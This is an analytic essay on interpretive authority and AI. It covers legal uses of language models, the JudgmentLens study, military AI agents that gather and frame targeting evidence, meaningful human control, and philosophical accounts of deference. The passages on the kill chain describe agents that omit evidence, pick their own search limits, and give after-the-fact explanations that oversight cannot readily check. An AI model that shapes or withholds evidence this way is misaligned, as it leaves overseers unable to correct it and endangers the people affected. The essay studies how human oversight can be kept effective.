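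The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave application a smaller role. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The ban plainly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car. Hart called this feature of rules open texture. Lawmakers cannot foresee every case, so they have not decided how to balance their aims in the cases they do not foresee. They wanted a quiet park, but had not considered whether quiet matters more than children's enjoyment of toy cars. An official faced with a toy car therefore has to choose, because studying the word "vehicle" will not reveal the answer.

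Two of Hart's contemporaries criticised this account. Lon Fuller argued that even the plain cases depend on the rule's purpose, and asked whether the ban would cover a working army truck mounted in the park as a war memorial. Ronald Dworkin denied that judges have that much freedom in hard cases, because the law's principles usually favour one answer.

If Hart is right, officials could let a machine handle the plain cases, provided somebody can tell which cases are plain. A language model can write equally fluent paragraphs about the car and the toy car, so the style of its answer is a poor guide to whether a case is plain.

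### When a model's reading passes for settled meaning

*Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (Razeghi, 2026) uses the term "interpretive misplacement" for treating a model's fluent reading as settled meaning when nobody has stated which sources, limits and values it rests on, what other readings are defensible, or which passages support it. This can happen even when the reading contains no false statements. For example, a model might tell the caseworker that an undeclared shared account is evidence of fraud when one tribunal has said so and two others have disagreed. Razeghi, a computer scientist at Harvard who draws on Gadamer, calls this smoothing over of legal disagreement "hermeneutic flattening".

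Razeghi's main remedy is an "artificial horizon", a written statement of the assumptions under which a system is supposed to work. For a legal assistant, it would name the jurisdiction, the levels of court, the period of case law and the commentaries that count as authoritative. It would also give the default method of interpretation, such as following the ordinary meaning of the words or the purpose of the law. Users would see the statement at the top of the screen and could switch to another, and the system would log every change.

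When the evidence allows more than one reading, Razeghi wants the system to show at least two that differ in their conclusions, evidence or assumptions. Each claim would either link to the exact passage that supports it or be tagged as uncertain or as going beyond the source.

For decisions that are hard to reverse, Razeghi adds a procedure called the Hermeneutic Safety Loop:

1. People and the system set out several interpretations of the situation.
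2. They record the values and factual assumptions behind each one.
3. The system compares the interpretations and links them to evidence.
4. People and the system select one to act on, and keep the remaining disagreements on file.
5. A named person authorises the decision, and the log records the grounds.

An evaluator would then grade the whole exchange on six criteria: whether the details fit the overall reading, how the system handles ambiguity, whether it offers real alternatives, how well it ties claims to evidence, whether it finds and repairs its own faults, and whether users can contest and revise the result.

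The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment, so it cannot show that these measures prevent misplaced trust. A careful law firm would expect many of them from a junior lawyer, and they make sense whether or not one accepts Razeghi's view that only people truly understand texts. Even with a declared horizon, a model told to use only certain cases may still draw on other material from its training. Razeghi also warns of "false transparency", in which a system supplies long explanations that give users no real way to test its assumptions. A caseworker with 96 seconds per claim would hardly have time to use a full record of competing readings, even an honest one.

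### Testing source links on court rulings

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentLens*, tested a tool with one of these features: it links a model's statements to the passages behind them. The tool is for people without legal training who need to understand a Chinese court ruling. They first surveyed 34 people who had been through legal proceedings and interviewed six of them. Half of those surveyed rated the difficulty of their ruling at least 4 out of 5, and 24 had trouble with the sections stating which evidence the court had admitted. One interviewee complained that AI systems had explained legal terms to him when he wanted to know why the judge had found his screenshots of money transfers insufficient.

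The tool presents a ruling as a summary, a timeline, a diagram of the court's reasoning and a table of evidence, among other views. The table separates what a party submitted from what the court accepted. Readers can click an icon beside a statement to see the highlighted passage in the ruling.

In the main experiment, 16 people without legal training each read two 14-page theft rulings, one as an ordinary PDF and the other in the tool. The researchers varied which ruling went with which format and which format came first. Participants answered five questions about each ruling, and one of the researchers marked the answers.

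| | PDF | JudgmentLens |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 14.7 minutes | 10.4 minutes |
| Workload (1 to 7, lower is better) | 4.61 | 2.96 |
| Self-rated understanding (1 to 7) | 3.95 | 5.45 |
| Marked answers (out of 10) | 7.75 | 8.81 |

The first three differences were statistically reliable, but the difference in marked answers was not. Its 95 per cent confidence interval ran from −0.11 to 2.24 points, so the tool may have improved comprehension by a useful amount or not at all. Participants felt that they understood more, and their answers might have confirmed this in a larger study. Without such a study, the feeling is weak evidence that they did, especially as readers who feel that they understand a ruling have less reason to check it.

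Chen and colleagues checked the tool's statements and links against the rulings before anyone used them. They acknowledge that they did not systematically show participants known AI errors. The experiment therefore cannot show whether source links help people notice a wrong reading, or whether automation bias would lead them to accept it unchecked.

Afterwards, the participants read a third ruling as a PDF with help from the chatbot DeepSeek. This task always came last and used a different case, so its results can't be fairly compared with the tool's, but the participants' remarks are still useful. One said "I did not know what to ask", because they did not know which points were important. Readers who use a chatbot have to do that part of the interpretation themselves. Participants rated how easily they could verify what they read at 5.50 out of 7 for the plain PDF, 4.63 for the tool and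 3.63 for the chatbot. Yet 13 of the 16 ranked the tool first for checking sources efficiently.

The tool displays an "AI Confidence" rating of how well the source passages support an answer. Chen and colleagues state that this is not a probability that the answer is correct, but a reader could easily take it for one because of the label.

### The dispute over language models in legal interpretation

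Judges often have to decide what the words of a contract or statute ordinarily mean, and many consult dictionaries. In *Generative Interpretation* (2024), the law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman propose that judges also consult language models. Models learn from an enormous amount of ordinary writing, cost far less than surveys, and may leave judges less room to pick whichever dictionary suits them. Arbel and Hoffman offer models as tools for judges and reject robot judges with the final say. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), a critique by Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, describes the two as the method's most careful supporters and replies mainly by rerunning their tests.

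One test concerned the Famiglios, whose prenuptial agreement measured the length of their marriage up to the filing of a divorce petition. The wife filed, withdrew the petition and filed again several years later, and millions of dollars depended on which date counted. Arbel and Hoffman gave the agreement to an OpenAI model and asked which filing mattered. For the next word in its answer, the model assigned a probability of 94.72 per cent to "second" and 0.68 per cent to "first".

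Judge Kevin Newsom of the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit tried a simpler method in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024). One question in the case was whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping" under an insurance policy. The court decided the case on other grounds, but Newsom wrote separately to report that the answers from ChatGPT and Google's Bard were both yes. He suggested that judges consider such answers as one source of evidence about ordinary meaning, and noted that they could publish their exact questions and the full replies.

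In a later case, *United States v. Deleon*, Newsom asked three models ten times each what "physically restrained" means. The wording varied, but the answers consistently required tangible force. The robber had only pointed a gun at a cashier, but the court still applied the longer sentence for physically restraining someone. The models' agreement therefore did not settle the phrase's legal meaning.

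Grimmelman and colleagues ask whether such methods are reliable, meaning that irrelevant changes do not alter the result, and whether they measure meaning in the first place. On reliability, their reruns went badly for the supporters:

- **The prenuptial agreement.** A later OpenAI model preferred "first" to "second" by more than 2 to 1. Its preference reversed when its sentence spoke of "the date of the" filing instead of "the" filing. When the question was multiple choice, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 models mostly chose option A, whichever date it contained.
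- **The trampoline.** The same two questions produced a "no" from ChatGPT. Over 1,000 repetitions on a GPT-3.5 model, Newsom's wording led to "yes" twice as often as "no", while opening with "whats landscaping mean?" led to "no" six times as often as "yes".
- **The flood.** Arbel and Hoffman had also studied whether "flood" in an insurance policy covers man-made floods. They compared the numerical codes that models use to represent phrases, which tend to be close together for similar phrases. Natural and man-made causes came out mixed together, suggesting that the distinction mattered little. Grimmelman and colleagues changed two technical settings, separately and then together, and the four combinations gave four different results. In one of them, the two kinds of cause separated.

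Numbers in a model's output are also easy to misread. Arbel and Hoffman asked ChatGPT how likely policyholders were to expect cover for a burglary, and it wrote "90%". The model generated this figure as text, just like the words around it. Grimmelmann and colleagues put the same question to GPT-4 and found that it gave the text "90%" a probability of about 54 per cent. Neither figure measures how many policyholders expect cover.

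A supporter could reply that disputes reach court because the language is unclear, so a good measure of usage should give mixed answers. This could explain why a model is split between "yes" and "no" on the trampoline, but not why the order of the options affects its answer about a divorce. The critics' results undermine the published findings but don't show how often a current model would change its answer, because they come from models that are now several generations old. To decide whether to use a model, a court would also want to know how often judges and dictionaries disagree.

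A model that always gave the same answer could still be wrong, so somebody has to compare its answers with an independent standard. Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams compared ChatGPT's answers about the meaning of statutory terms with a survey of 2,800 English speakers. Grimmelmann and colleagues report that three of the four ways of questioning the model gave significantly different results from the survey. They see some reason for optimism in this early research, but every new method would need its own test.

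Other supporters have used weaker standards. Newsom was reassured because the model's answer in *Snell* "squared with my own impression", but a judge who trusts a model only when it agrees with her learns little from it. The appellate lawyer Adam Unikowsky found that Claude decided 27 of 37 Supreme Court cases as the Court had. He often thought Claude's analysis was more persuasive than the Court's, but anyone who thinks so cannot use the Court's decisions to measure Claude's accuracy.

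Grimmelman and colleagues also argue that a ruling is legitimate only if the judge reached it through a proper process of reasoning. If a judge let an octopus choose the winner and then wrote a flawless opinion, she would not have judged the case. Cox's Judge Mann, who tosses a coin and publishes other reasons, would fail this test even though Cox considers his choice rational. The objection is strong against having a model write an entire opinion, but weaker against a judge who asks a model one question about usage, says so, and gives her own reasons for the ruling. Newsom's openness about his questions also let his critics repeat them and find the problem.

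Arbel and Hoffman suggest that the parties to a contract could agree in advance on a model and a method for resolving disputes. Grimmelmann and colleagues answer that the parties would also have to fix details of wording and settings that may decide the outcome, so they might as well negotiate the disputed point. If the parties did agree, the output could have interpretive authority between them, as a coin toss would if they had agreed to one. That authority would come from their consent, so it would hold even if the model had misread the contract.

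## When an AI agent gathers and frames the evidence

A judge who asks a model what "landscaping" means chooses the question herself and can read the whole insurance policy. Someone who relies on an AI agent might not choose the questions or see all the evidence. Suppose the welfare office has an agent prepare its fraud files. For the woman whose payments go into her sister's account, the agent picks which records to search, when to stop searching and what to put in the summary. It finds the shared account but never searches the mailbox that holds the bank's letter closing the woman's own account. The caseworker still decides whether to stop the payments, but the file she uses makes fraud look likely.

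In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) argues that when AI agents gather and frame evidence for armed forces, the judgement of the person who approves a strike no longer serves the purpose people want it to serve. The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Davidovic, a philosopher at the University of Iowa and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, focuses on data fusion, which combines drone video, radar, satellite images, intercepted messages and informants' reports into one picture of the battlefield.

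She wrote in her April 2026 paper that it was unclear how far armed forces had got with such agents. In June the Pentagon announced Agent Network. Edwards (2026) reports in *Pentagon Launches ‘Agent Network’ to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* that the network's agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into structured options for commanders within seconds. People are to keep authority over targeting decisions.

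### What the agent takes over

Older fusion software works towards goals that somebody programmed in advance, such as raising an alert when something crosses a perimeter. An agent built on a language model can take a new goal in plain words. In one of Davidovic's examples, a commander says that one of several trucks may hold a hostage. The agent searches the available feeds, finds that three cameras show a patch of blue like the hostage's clothing, and reports which truck is the likeliest. She puts this usefulness down to four features:

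- Initiative: the agent can send a drone for another look or switch sensors without asking anyone, and it determines when to consult a person.
- Interpretation: it can combine material that nobody has put into a standard format. If a drone shows four vehicles but a patrol reports "a small convoy" and intercepted fuel requests suggest another number, the agent may treat the mismatch as a clue.
- Goal-directedness: it breaks an order such as "maintain air superiority over sector 7" into smaller goals, and reorders them when a new radar track appears.
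- Dynamic memory: it stores what it has observed and done, and draws on this later. It might raise its estimate of the threat in a quiet area because a similar pattern once came before an ambush.

Davidovic argues that each feature moves authority from people to the system. She uses "normative authority" to mean the right and power to make morally and legally important choices, and "epistemic authority" to mean the right and obligation to form the beliefs that such choices rest on. Philosophers more often use "epistemic authority" to describe someone whose beliefs others have good reason to adopt.

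An agent that can act on its own initiative takes over some epistemic and normative authority, because it decides how much evidence is enough when it ends a search. When it interprets the evidence, epistemic authority shifts to the agent, and it becomes harder to see how the agent reached its conclusion. When it breaks a commander's order into smaller goals, it reinterprets what the commander intended, which shifts normative authority to the agent. Because memory changes the context in which the agent does all this, it may treat two situations differently even though they look the same to an observer, who cannot easily tell whether the agent had more information or made a mistake.

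Her definitions include a right, and nobody has given an agent the right to decide anything, but the power moves to the agent. The commander keeps her interpretive authority but may no longer have what she needs to use it well.

### From the four features to an ineffectual judgement

People want human judgement in the kill chain for different reasons, including safety, responsibility, human dignity and the stability of institutions. The current draft in the treaty talks on autonomous weapons calls for "context-appropriate human judgment and control", and the negotiators still disagree about what that involves. Davidovic does not choose among the reasons. She proposes a minimum that human judgement must meet to serve any of them, and argues as follows:

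1. Human judgement does its work only if it is a key part of both the explanation and the justification of the outcome. By an explanation she means what people would ordinarily point to first if someone asked why things turned out as they did.
2. Data fusion and intelligence analysis are often the main reason why a force hit one target and not another, and any justification of the strike relies on them.
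3. When an agent does this work, it supplies the initiative and the interpretation.
4. Human judgement in that part of the kill chain therefore falls below the minimum, even if a person signs off on the strike.

Davidovic limits the conclusion to language-model agents that do data fusion or battle management in lethal settings. She thinks people can still reduce some risks of simpler tools, such as object-recognition software that selects targets for one-way attack drones.

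She finds the conclusion fairly intuitive, because displacing people's authority means making their judgement insignificant to the outcome. But displacement comes in degrees. An agent that chooses which sensor to try next has taken over one choice, and the commander may still make others that matter more. The argument therefore depends on how much of the work an agent does in a given deployment.

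### Judgement before, during and after the agent's work

A critic could say that people already exercised their judgement when they designed and tested the agent. Davidovic accepts that a person need not decide at every step, but she argues that once an agent has turned an order into its own smaller goals and revised them from memory, neither the developers' intentions nor the commander's can explain why it put forward a particular target. She considers how far human judgement can be removed from the choice of target one of the most important questions in the debate, but she doesn't say how to measure that distance.

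The critic could also point to live oversight, in which people watch the agent and step in when it goes wrong. Davidovic takes this objection seriously but finds it hard to imagine an oversight mechanism that is not itself an agent, because a fusion agent makes so many choices so quickly. The human supervisors would then be judging whether a monitoring agent works properly rather than whether a building is a barracks, which requires people with different training.

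The remaining objection is that a commander looks at the evidence and makes the final decision. Davidovic answers with the example of a prosecutor who receives a file from a police officer. According to the file, someone resembling the suspect was near the scene, and the suspect owns the type of gun the killer used. The officer has left out a video that supports the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor charges the suspect, who is found months later to be innocent. If asked why this happened, people would point to what the officer left out, even though the prosecutor wrote and submitted the charges.

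The example is convincing partly because the officer left something as important as an alibi out of the file. If the officer had included it, two prosecutors might still have disagreed about whether to charge, and their own judgement would have explained the difference. Similarly, a fused picture of the battlefield can explain why a commander was considering this building and not the one beside it, but it does not fully explain why she struck that night, with a family living next door, when she could have waited.

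Davidovic holds that evidence is the main determinant in most cases, even when prosecutors act properly. If that made the prosecutor's judgement ineffectual, most trial judges' judgement would be ineffectual too, because their verdicts also depend mainly on what witnesses tell them. Her minimum for human judgement is more plausible if it requires that judgement to be an important part of the explanation of the decision, but not necessarily the first thing people mention. A commander who really weighs the danger to the family could then meet it, unless the agent also supplied that weighing and she simply accepted it.

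### Sign-off as window-dressing

Davidovic rejects a ban on using these agents for data fusion and intelligence analysis as unrealistic, because armed forces already use language models and are investing in agents. She recommends instead that governments stop treating human judgement as a central safeguard where it cannot be effective. Nominal human involvement there is "little more than window-dressing", and may do harm by drawing attention away from measures that would work. The measures she names are testing people and agents together in realistic conditions, having testers try to make the system fail, and using control software with parts that no language model interprets. She also wants limits on how far human judgement may be from the outcome, set according to why that judgement was wanted.

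For Agent Network, this would mean that the Pentagon had to show the system is safe through the testing and operational evaluation it has promised. Its other promise, human authority over targeting, would not count as evidence of safety. Her claim about distraction is plausible, since an official who believes a signature has dealt with a risk has less reason to fund other safeguards. But she gives no example of a force that neglected testing for this reason, so her claim remains a prediction.

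One of her recommendations also weakens her argument. She argues that a language model would interpret even an explicit rule about when to consult a person, so the rule would not keep the initiative with people. But if engineers can build parts that no model interprets, they could build a lock that holds every target until an officer has opened the original video. The officer might still misread the video, or the drone might have filmed the wrong street, but the agent could not skip the step.

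### Human staff select evidence too

Commanders and judges have always worked from material that other people chose. No general could have checked what each of the 2,000 or so people in the US Army's targeting cell of 2003 left out. But when a sergeant in that cell decided that some vehicles were ambulances, human judgement helped to explain what followed, even though it was not the general's. If an agent classifies the vehicles instead, perhaps nobody has judged what they were. How much this matters depends on what the person making the final decision can do about the agent's selection.

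A commander can ask an intelligence officer why he thinks the building is a barracks and what he could not find out. She can ask an agent the same questions, but it will generate a new answer, which may not match how it selected the evidence. People also give inaccurate accounts of their reasons, but an officer's colleagues may have seen the same material and could contradict him.

A log of the agent's searches would be better evidence of where it looked than its own account. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), a design for the Brazilian armed forces, requires human approval for recommendations that could affect weapons, and a justification that officers can trace to the data sources consulted. The justification shows which sources the agent used, but officers would also need to know where it did not look. INSS's *The Agentic Database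 and Military Command*, from the US National Defense University, argues that knowing which data an algorithm weighted most heavily does not explain the ethical judgement about whether to act.

If the system gives no reasons, the person can do little more than pass on its conclusion. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) discusses Herbert, a hiring executive who rejects an applicant because an accredited system recommended it. He does not know that the system is biased against Black women. Herbert can explain why he trusted the system, but not why it recommended rejecting her.

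A police officer also has a reason to pass on an alibi because he could lose his job for hiding it. In *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors, who receive the evidence, have a duty to learn of anything favourable to the defendant that the police hold. An AI agent has no job to lose, but an organisation could adopt a similar rule and hold a commander or supplier responsible for what the agent omits. This would be fair only if the commander or supplier had some way to discover the omissions.

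Scale makes such omissions more serious. More than 100,000 personnel use Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting platform (Harper, 2026). If one agent filtered evidence for that many people, they would tend to miss the same things, whereas different analysts often miss different things. Developers could correct the fault for everyone at once, but only if somebody noticed it.

Access to the raw material helps people notice what the agent left out. A prosecutor who doubts a file can call the alibi witness, and a commander can open the drone video if her screen links to it. But Maven takes in data from more than 150 sources, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, and she can't tell from a fluent summary which one to check. An organisation could therefore show people a random sample of what the agent discarded. It could also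 plant facts like the alibi in test material and count how often they reach the decision-maker.

Davidovic is right that a commander's signature adds little if she cannot question the AI agent's selection of evidence, look beyond it, or change the outcome because of what she finds. It is hard to call her involvement merely for show when she can do all three. Davidovic would doubt that anyone has time for this, and she may be right in many deployments, but a lack of time would also prevent a commander from checking the work of a large human staff.

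### Tracking and tracing

Other writers look for human authority mostly outside the moment of decision. According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate in a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) gave it a philosophical definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They agree with Davidovic that having a person in the loop is not enough, because that person may influence one part of a process but not the parts that matter more morally. But they think people can control a system from further away if it meets two conditions.

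Under the tracking condition, the system must respond reliably to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. For example, it would report children at the target if, and only if, they were there. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that separated photographs of wolves and huskies without a mistake. It had learned to detect snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

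The Pentagon could test whether Agent Network tracks human reasons by running the same exercise twice, with one fact changed, such as a playground beside the building, and seeing whether the commander receives different options. Someone would also have to decide how reliable the tracking must be and whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven include the reasons of designers and legislators as well as those of the officer on duty.

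Kozlovski points out that reasons do not always settle what to do. Sometimes neither option is better, yet the two are not equally good, as when someone must choose between careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. A commander may face such a choice between striking now on fair evidence and waiting for better evidence at the risk of losing the target. If the agent presents only the strike, it makes that choice for her, and she may not realise that she had one. Kozlovski leaves the remedy to future research, but the agent would at least have to show her both options.

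The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold her to account for those effects. Programmers may know a system's limits but assume that commanders answer for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the system. Nobody then meets the condition, because no one person has both kinds of understanding, and the result may be a responsibility gap.

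This partly answers Davidovic's point about distance, because tracing does not require anyone to have foreseen the particular target. If a commander uses an agent knowing that it tends to stop looking for civilians once it has identified a vehicle, she understands enough to answer for what happens. Dynamic memory is a bigger problem, because after a month of operations an agent may behave differently from the one she trained with. The force would have to retest it regularly or limit what it carries over from one operation to the next.

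Designers have duties too. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare the user to a pilot, who should check before take-off that the aircraft will let him do what he ought to do, but must rely on engineers and inspectors. They conclude that designers must not make such checks impossible or unduly difficult. An agent that deleted everything it gathered but did not use would fail this requirement.

*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) proposes replacing the word "control" with "command", because a chain of decisions precedes the deployment of a weapon. A clear chain of command helps show who approved an agent and for what purpose, but not whether anyone examined the case in which the agent was wrong.

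### The anchor framework

In *The Ineliminable Anchor*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) would let machines take over execution, checking and routine decisions, as long as people or institutions keep the power to set and revise the purposes and standards. They say this human role cannot be eliminated from systems that serve human purposes. As worded, that claim is nearly true by definition, and their result about checking is more informative.

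Li and colleagues use "anchor" to mean a point at which information or judgement from outside enters the system. Suppose that an agent keeps to its goal in one run and drifts from it in another, but both runs leave identical records. Anyone who reads only the records must give the same verdict on both runs, and will be wrong about one of them. Li and colleagues compare this to a bibliography, where an invented reference can look exactly like a real one until someone searches for the work. Adding checkers who read the same record does not help.

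The same applies to a target file. If every source an agent consulted had copied one old database, the file would list the building as a barracks whether or not it had since become a school. A commander could read the file carefully and still not know which it was, as apparently happened to the reviewers before the Minab strike. This supports Davidovic's doubts about sign-off, but it also suggests a remedy, which is to observe the building again. A second sensor might do that as well as a person could, so the result does not show that the checker must be human.

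Li and colleagues also work out how far apart the checks can be. Suppose each step of a task is correct with probability at least *p*, given that the earlier steps were. A run of *L* steps is then entirely correct with probability at least *p*^*L*. If the designer wants this figure to be at least *τ*, the longest run between checks is

*L*\* = ln *τ* / ln *p*, rounded down.

With *p* = 0.95 and *τ* = 0.5, this gives 13 steps, so a 100-step task needs eight checks. If each check corrects an existing error with probability at least 0.99 and leaves correct work alone, the chance that any of the eight leaves an error in place is at most 3.8 per cent. Under the same assumptions, the chance that a single check at the end leaves an error in place is at most 1 per cent.

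One check does better than eight partly because the figure of 3.8 per cent includes errors that a later check might repair, and because the model assumes that the final checker does as well after 100 steps as after 13. A check at the end also comes too late to stop an irreversible action in the middle. In a kill chain the final check is the commander's sign-off, and Davidovic's argument gives reason to doubt the 0.99 correction rate. If the file concealed so much that the commander corrected only half of the errors, the limit would rise from 1 per cent to about 50. These numbers are illustrations, and Li and colleagues say that each deployment has to measure its own.

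Where the rules require an answerable person to sign, Li and colleagues want that person to have the evidence, time and powers to do more than approve. For Agent Network, this would mean giving the commander, before any strike, at least one current source that the agent did not select, and the power to send the agent back or stop it. It would also mean checking that the running system changes what it proposes when someone with authority tightens the standard for civilian harm. Li and colleagues list this last matter among their open questions.

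However, a person can control the standards without judging each case. A commander can forbid strikes on schools and revise that rule whenever she likes, but someone or something must still decide whether a particular building with a painted wall and an empty yard is a school. Unless the rules require a person's signature, the framework lets her leave that decision to a machine that has passed its tests.

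## Whether to defer to a more reliable machine

If a machine distinguishes schools from barracks more accurately than the officers who use it, an officer who insists on deciding for herself will cause deaths she could have prevented. A caseworker who prefers her own reading of the files to a more reliable program's will cut off rent money to a larger number of honest people. In both cases, the mistakes harm people other than the one who made them. This is the strongest case for giving up interpretive authority, and the legal philosopher Joseph Raz worked out much of its logic decades ago, with human authorities in mind.

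### Raz on following an authority

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz held that authorities exist to serve the people they direct. His normal justification thesis states that a directive binds you if you would conform better to the reasons you already have by following it than by deciding for yourself. A skier, for example, already has reason to avoid avalanches. If she would avoid more of them by obeying the ranger's closures than by examining the snow herself, the closures bind her. They may not bind a snow scientist skiing beside her, because the thesis compares the authority with each person separately. Owens, in *What Is the Problem with Authority?*, summarises the idea as the claim that letting someone else decide makes sense when it makes you likelier to do what you ought to do anyway.

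Raz also held that a directive pre-empts the reasons behind it, meaning that it replaces the person's own weighing of them. Suppose two business partners take a dispute to an arbitrator, who considers what each put into the firm and then rules. If the partners weigh her ruling against those contributions, they count the same facts twice and lose the benefit of asking her.

Robert Paul Wolff argued that authority is incompatible with moral autonomy, a conflict that Gur (2024) examines in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*. A follower of Raz can answer that the skier uses her own judgement when she works out that the ranger knows more about snow than she does. This answer assumes that she can find out whom to trust. Placani's *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* criticises Raz's requirement that people be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an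 authority is legitimate. An office that buys software still has good reason to insist on a similar requirement. If its caseworkers have seen only the supplier's brochure, they have no good grounds for following the program, even if it does outperform them.

Raz's thesis concerns directives, so it applies most directly to a manager who orders caseworkers to follow a fraud score. Applying it to the score itself, which is not a directive, requires an account of authority over belief.

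### From action to belief

In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Linda Zagzebski holds that a person may adopt another's belief without deliberating if she conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth that way than by working the matter out herself. She still has her own reasons but doesn't weigh them against the other person's belief, just as a driver who stops at a red light knows that she is in a hurry but doesn't weigh her hurry against the law. Lackey (2018) sets out this account in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* before arguing against it.

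The main argument for pre-emption concerns track records. Raz imagined someone who first makes up his own mind and then gives the authority's verdict some extra weight whenever they disagree. He makes mistakes only as often as the authority does when the extra weight changes his mind, but at his own higher rate when it doesn't. Raz concluded that, without other relevant information, the person would do better to follow the authority every time.

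Zagzebski supports this with experiments on guessing which of two lights will flash. When green flashes 75 per cent of the time, rats learn to always choose green, while people choose it about 75 per cent of the time. If the flashes come in random order, the rats are right 75 per cent of the time and the people 62.5 per cent (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

### Lackey's objection

Lackey objects that someone who has set aside all her own reasons cannot notice when an authority has made a plain error. Suppose a trusted pastor tells a parishioner that women are morally inferior to men. She can recognise the claim as outrageous only by comparing it with what she already knows about men and women, but pre-emption requires her to set that knowledge aside.

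Zagzebski replies that an outrageous claim can make a person stop treating the speaker as an authority, as when a doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life. Lackey points out that the advice then becomes to follow an authority unless there is strong evidence against doing so, which anyone who weighs evidence could accept. Lackey also notes that the track-record argument does not require people to replace their own reasons with the authority's word, because a person who treats that word as evidence strong enough to outweigh everything else will be right exactly as often.

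Her alternative is to treat experts as advisers, whose word is one piece of evidence among others. Jurors do this when they hear experts from both sides. Advisers explain their reasons and answer questions, so people can judge them partly on how well they do so, even if they can't tell whether the advisers are right. This way of judging works badly for language models, which can produce clear, patient explanations of wrong answers as easily as of right ones.

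In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann defends a narrower kind of pre-emption. He argues that an expert's verdict screens off a layperson's reasons only if they belong to the expert's field and the expert has presumably already considered them. He compares this to learning that a red lamp is shining on some widgets, after which their red appearance no longer counts as evidence of their colour. The layperson may still use evidence that the expert lacks, or her own knowledge of other experts' opinions.

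Grundmann also warns against relying on a feeling that a claim is absurd. Suppose a rope fits tightly round the equator and somebody makes it 12 metres longer. Most people guess that the gap between rope and ground would be close to zero, but it would be about 1.9 metres (12 / 2π) all the way round.

In the benefit case, the two philosophers disagree less than their labels suggest. Both would let the caseworker use the bank's letter closing the woman's account if the program was not given it. They disagree about whether the caseworker may dispute the program's output by citing the shared account itself, which the program has already factored in.

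### When weighing beats replacing

Suppose a program classifies 1,000 disputed claims as fraudulent or honest and gets 900 right. A caseworker working alone would get 750 right, and her mistakes are unrelated to the program's. The two will disagree about 300 claims, and the program will be right about 225 of those.

| What the caseworker does | Overrides | Correct overrides | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
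| Always follows the program | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Overrides it whenever she disagrees | 300 | 75 | 750 |
| Overrides a random third of the disagreements | 100 | 25 | 850 |
| Overrides it only on strong evidence it lacked | 60 | 45 | 930 |

The third row resembles the half-measure that Raz criticised. The figure of 45 correct overrides in the last row is an assumption, but it shows how someone who is less reliable overall can improve on a more reliable machine. If the program is right in a share *a* of cases, and she overrides it in a share *s* and is right in a fraction *q* of those, the share of correct decisions is

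*a* + *s*(2*q* − 1).

Overriding therefore helps when *q*, the proportion of her overrides that are right, is above one half, and does harm when it is below. Her accuracy across all the files does not appear in the formula.

Weighing the evidence correctly leads to the same policy. Before the caseworker looks at a file, the odds are 9 to 1 that the program is right. She is three times as likely to disagree with it when it is wrong as when it is right, so her disagreement reduces the odds to 3 to 1, and she should still follow the program. But if she finds a letter that is 27 times as likely to be in the file when the program is wrong as when it is right, the letter alone changes the odds from 9 to 1 in the program's favor to 3 to 1 against it, and she should override it.

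Someone who weighed evidence perfectly would thus never do worse, on average, than someone who always deferred. People weigh evidence badly when they overrate their own opinion or count the shared account twice. Lackey proposes following an authority except when one knows that it is wrong. Overriding the authority under this policy would never be a mistake, because nobody can know something false. But the caseworker can only act on feeling sure, and how often officials are right when they feel sure is an empirical question.

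### Whether an AI system can be an epistemic authority

An epistemic authority is, roughly, a source in a much better position than you to know about some subject, and able to help you learn about it. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, thinks that some AI systems could qualify, but he rejects pre-emption for them. Because a system's reasoning is opaque and its record impressive, he argues, users may assume that it has already taken their own reasons into account. He would have a user withhold or reconsider deference in four situations:

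- The question lies outside the area in which the system has proved itself.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

A user who finds none of the four problems defers to the machine. Lange calls this approach a total-evidence view, on which an output adds to the user's reasons without replacing them. In practice it comes close to Grundmann's restricted pre-emption, since the user adopts the output unless they find one of the problems.

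The last of the four is the hardest for the caseworker to apply. She can ask a human expert whether he has seen the bank's letter, but if an AI agent prepared the file without searching the mailbox, she may not realise that her evidence is new. She needs at least a list of what the agent read. Lange suggests that users can also give the system the missing evidence and ask for an updated assessment. That is sensible, but a language model may change its answer just because the user seems to want it to. She should therefore also check whether an irrelevant letter changes the answer too.

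Lange expects few current systems to meet his standard, though some narrow medical-imaging tools come close. Other philosophers doubt that reliability could ever be enough. On the standard view, an epistemic authority knows or understands more than a novice, which seems to exclude anything without beliefs. In 2025, Rico Hauswald proposed revising that view so that people could defer to a language model if its outputs were reliable indicators of the truth.

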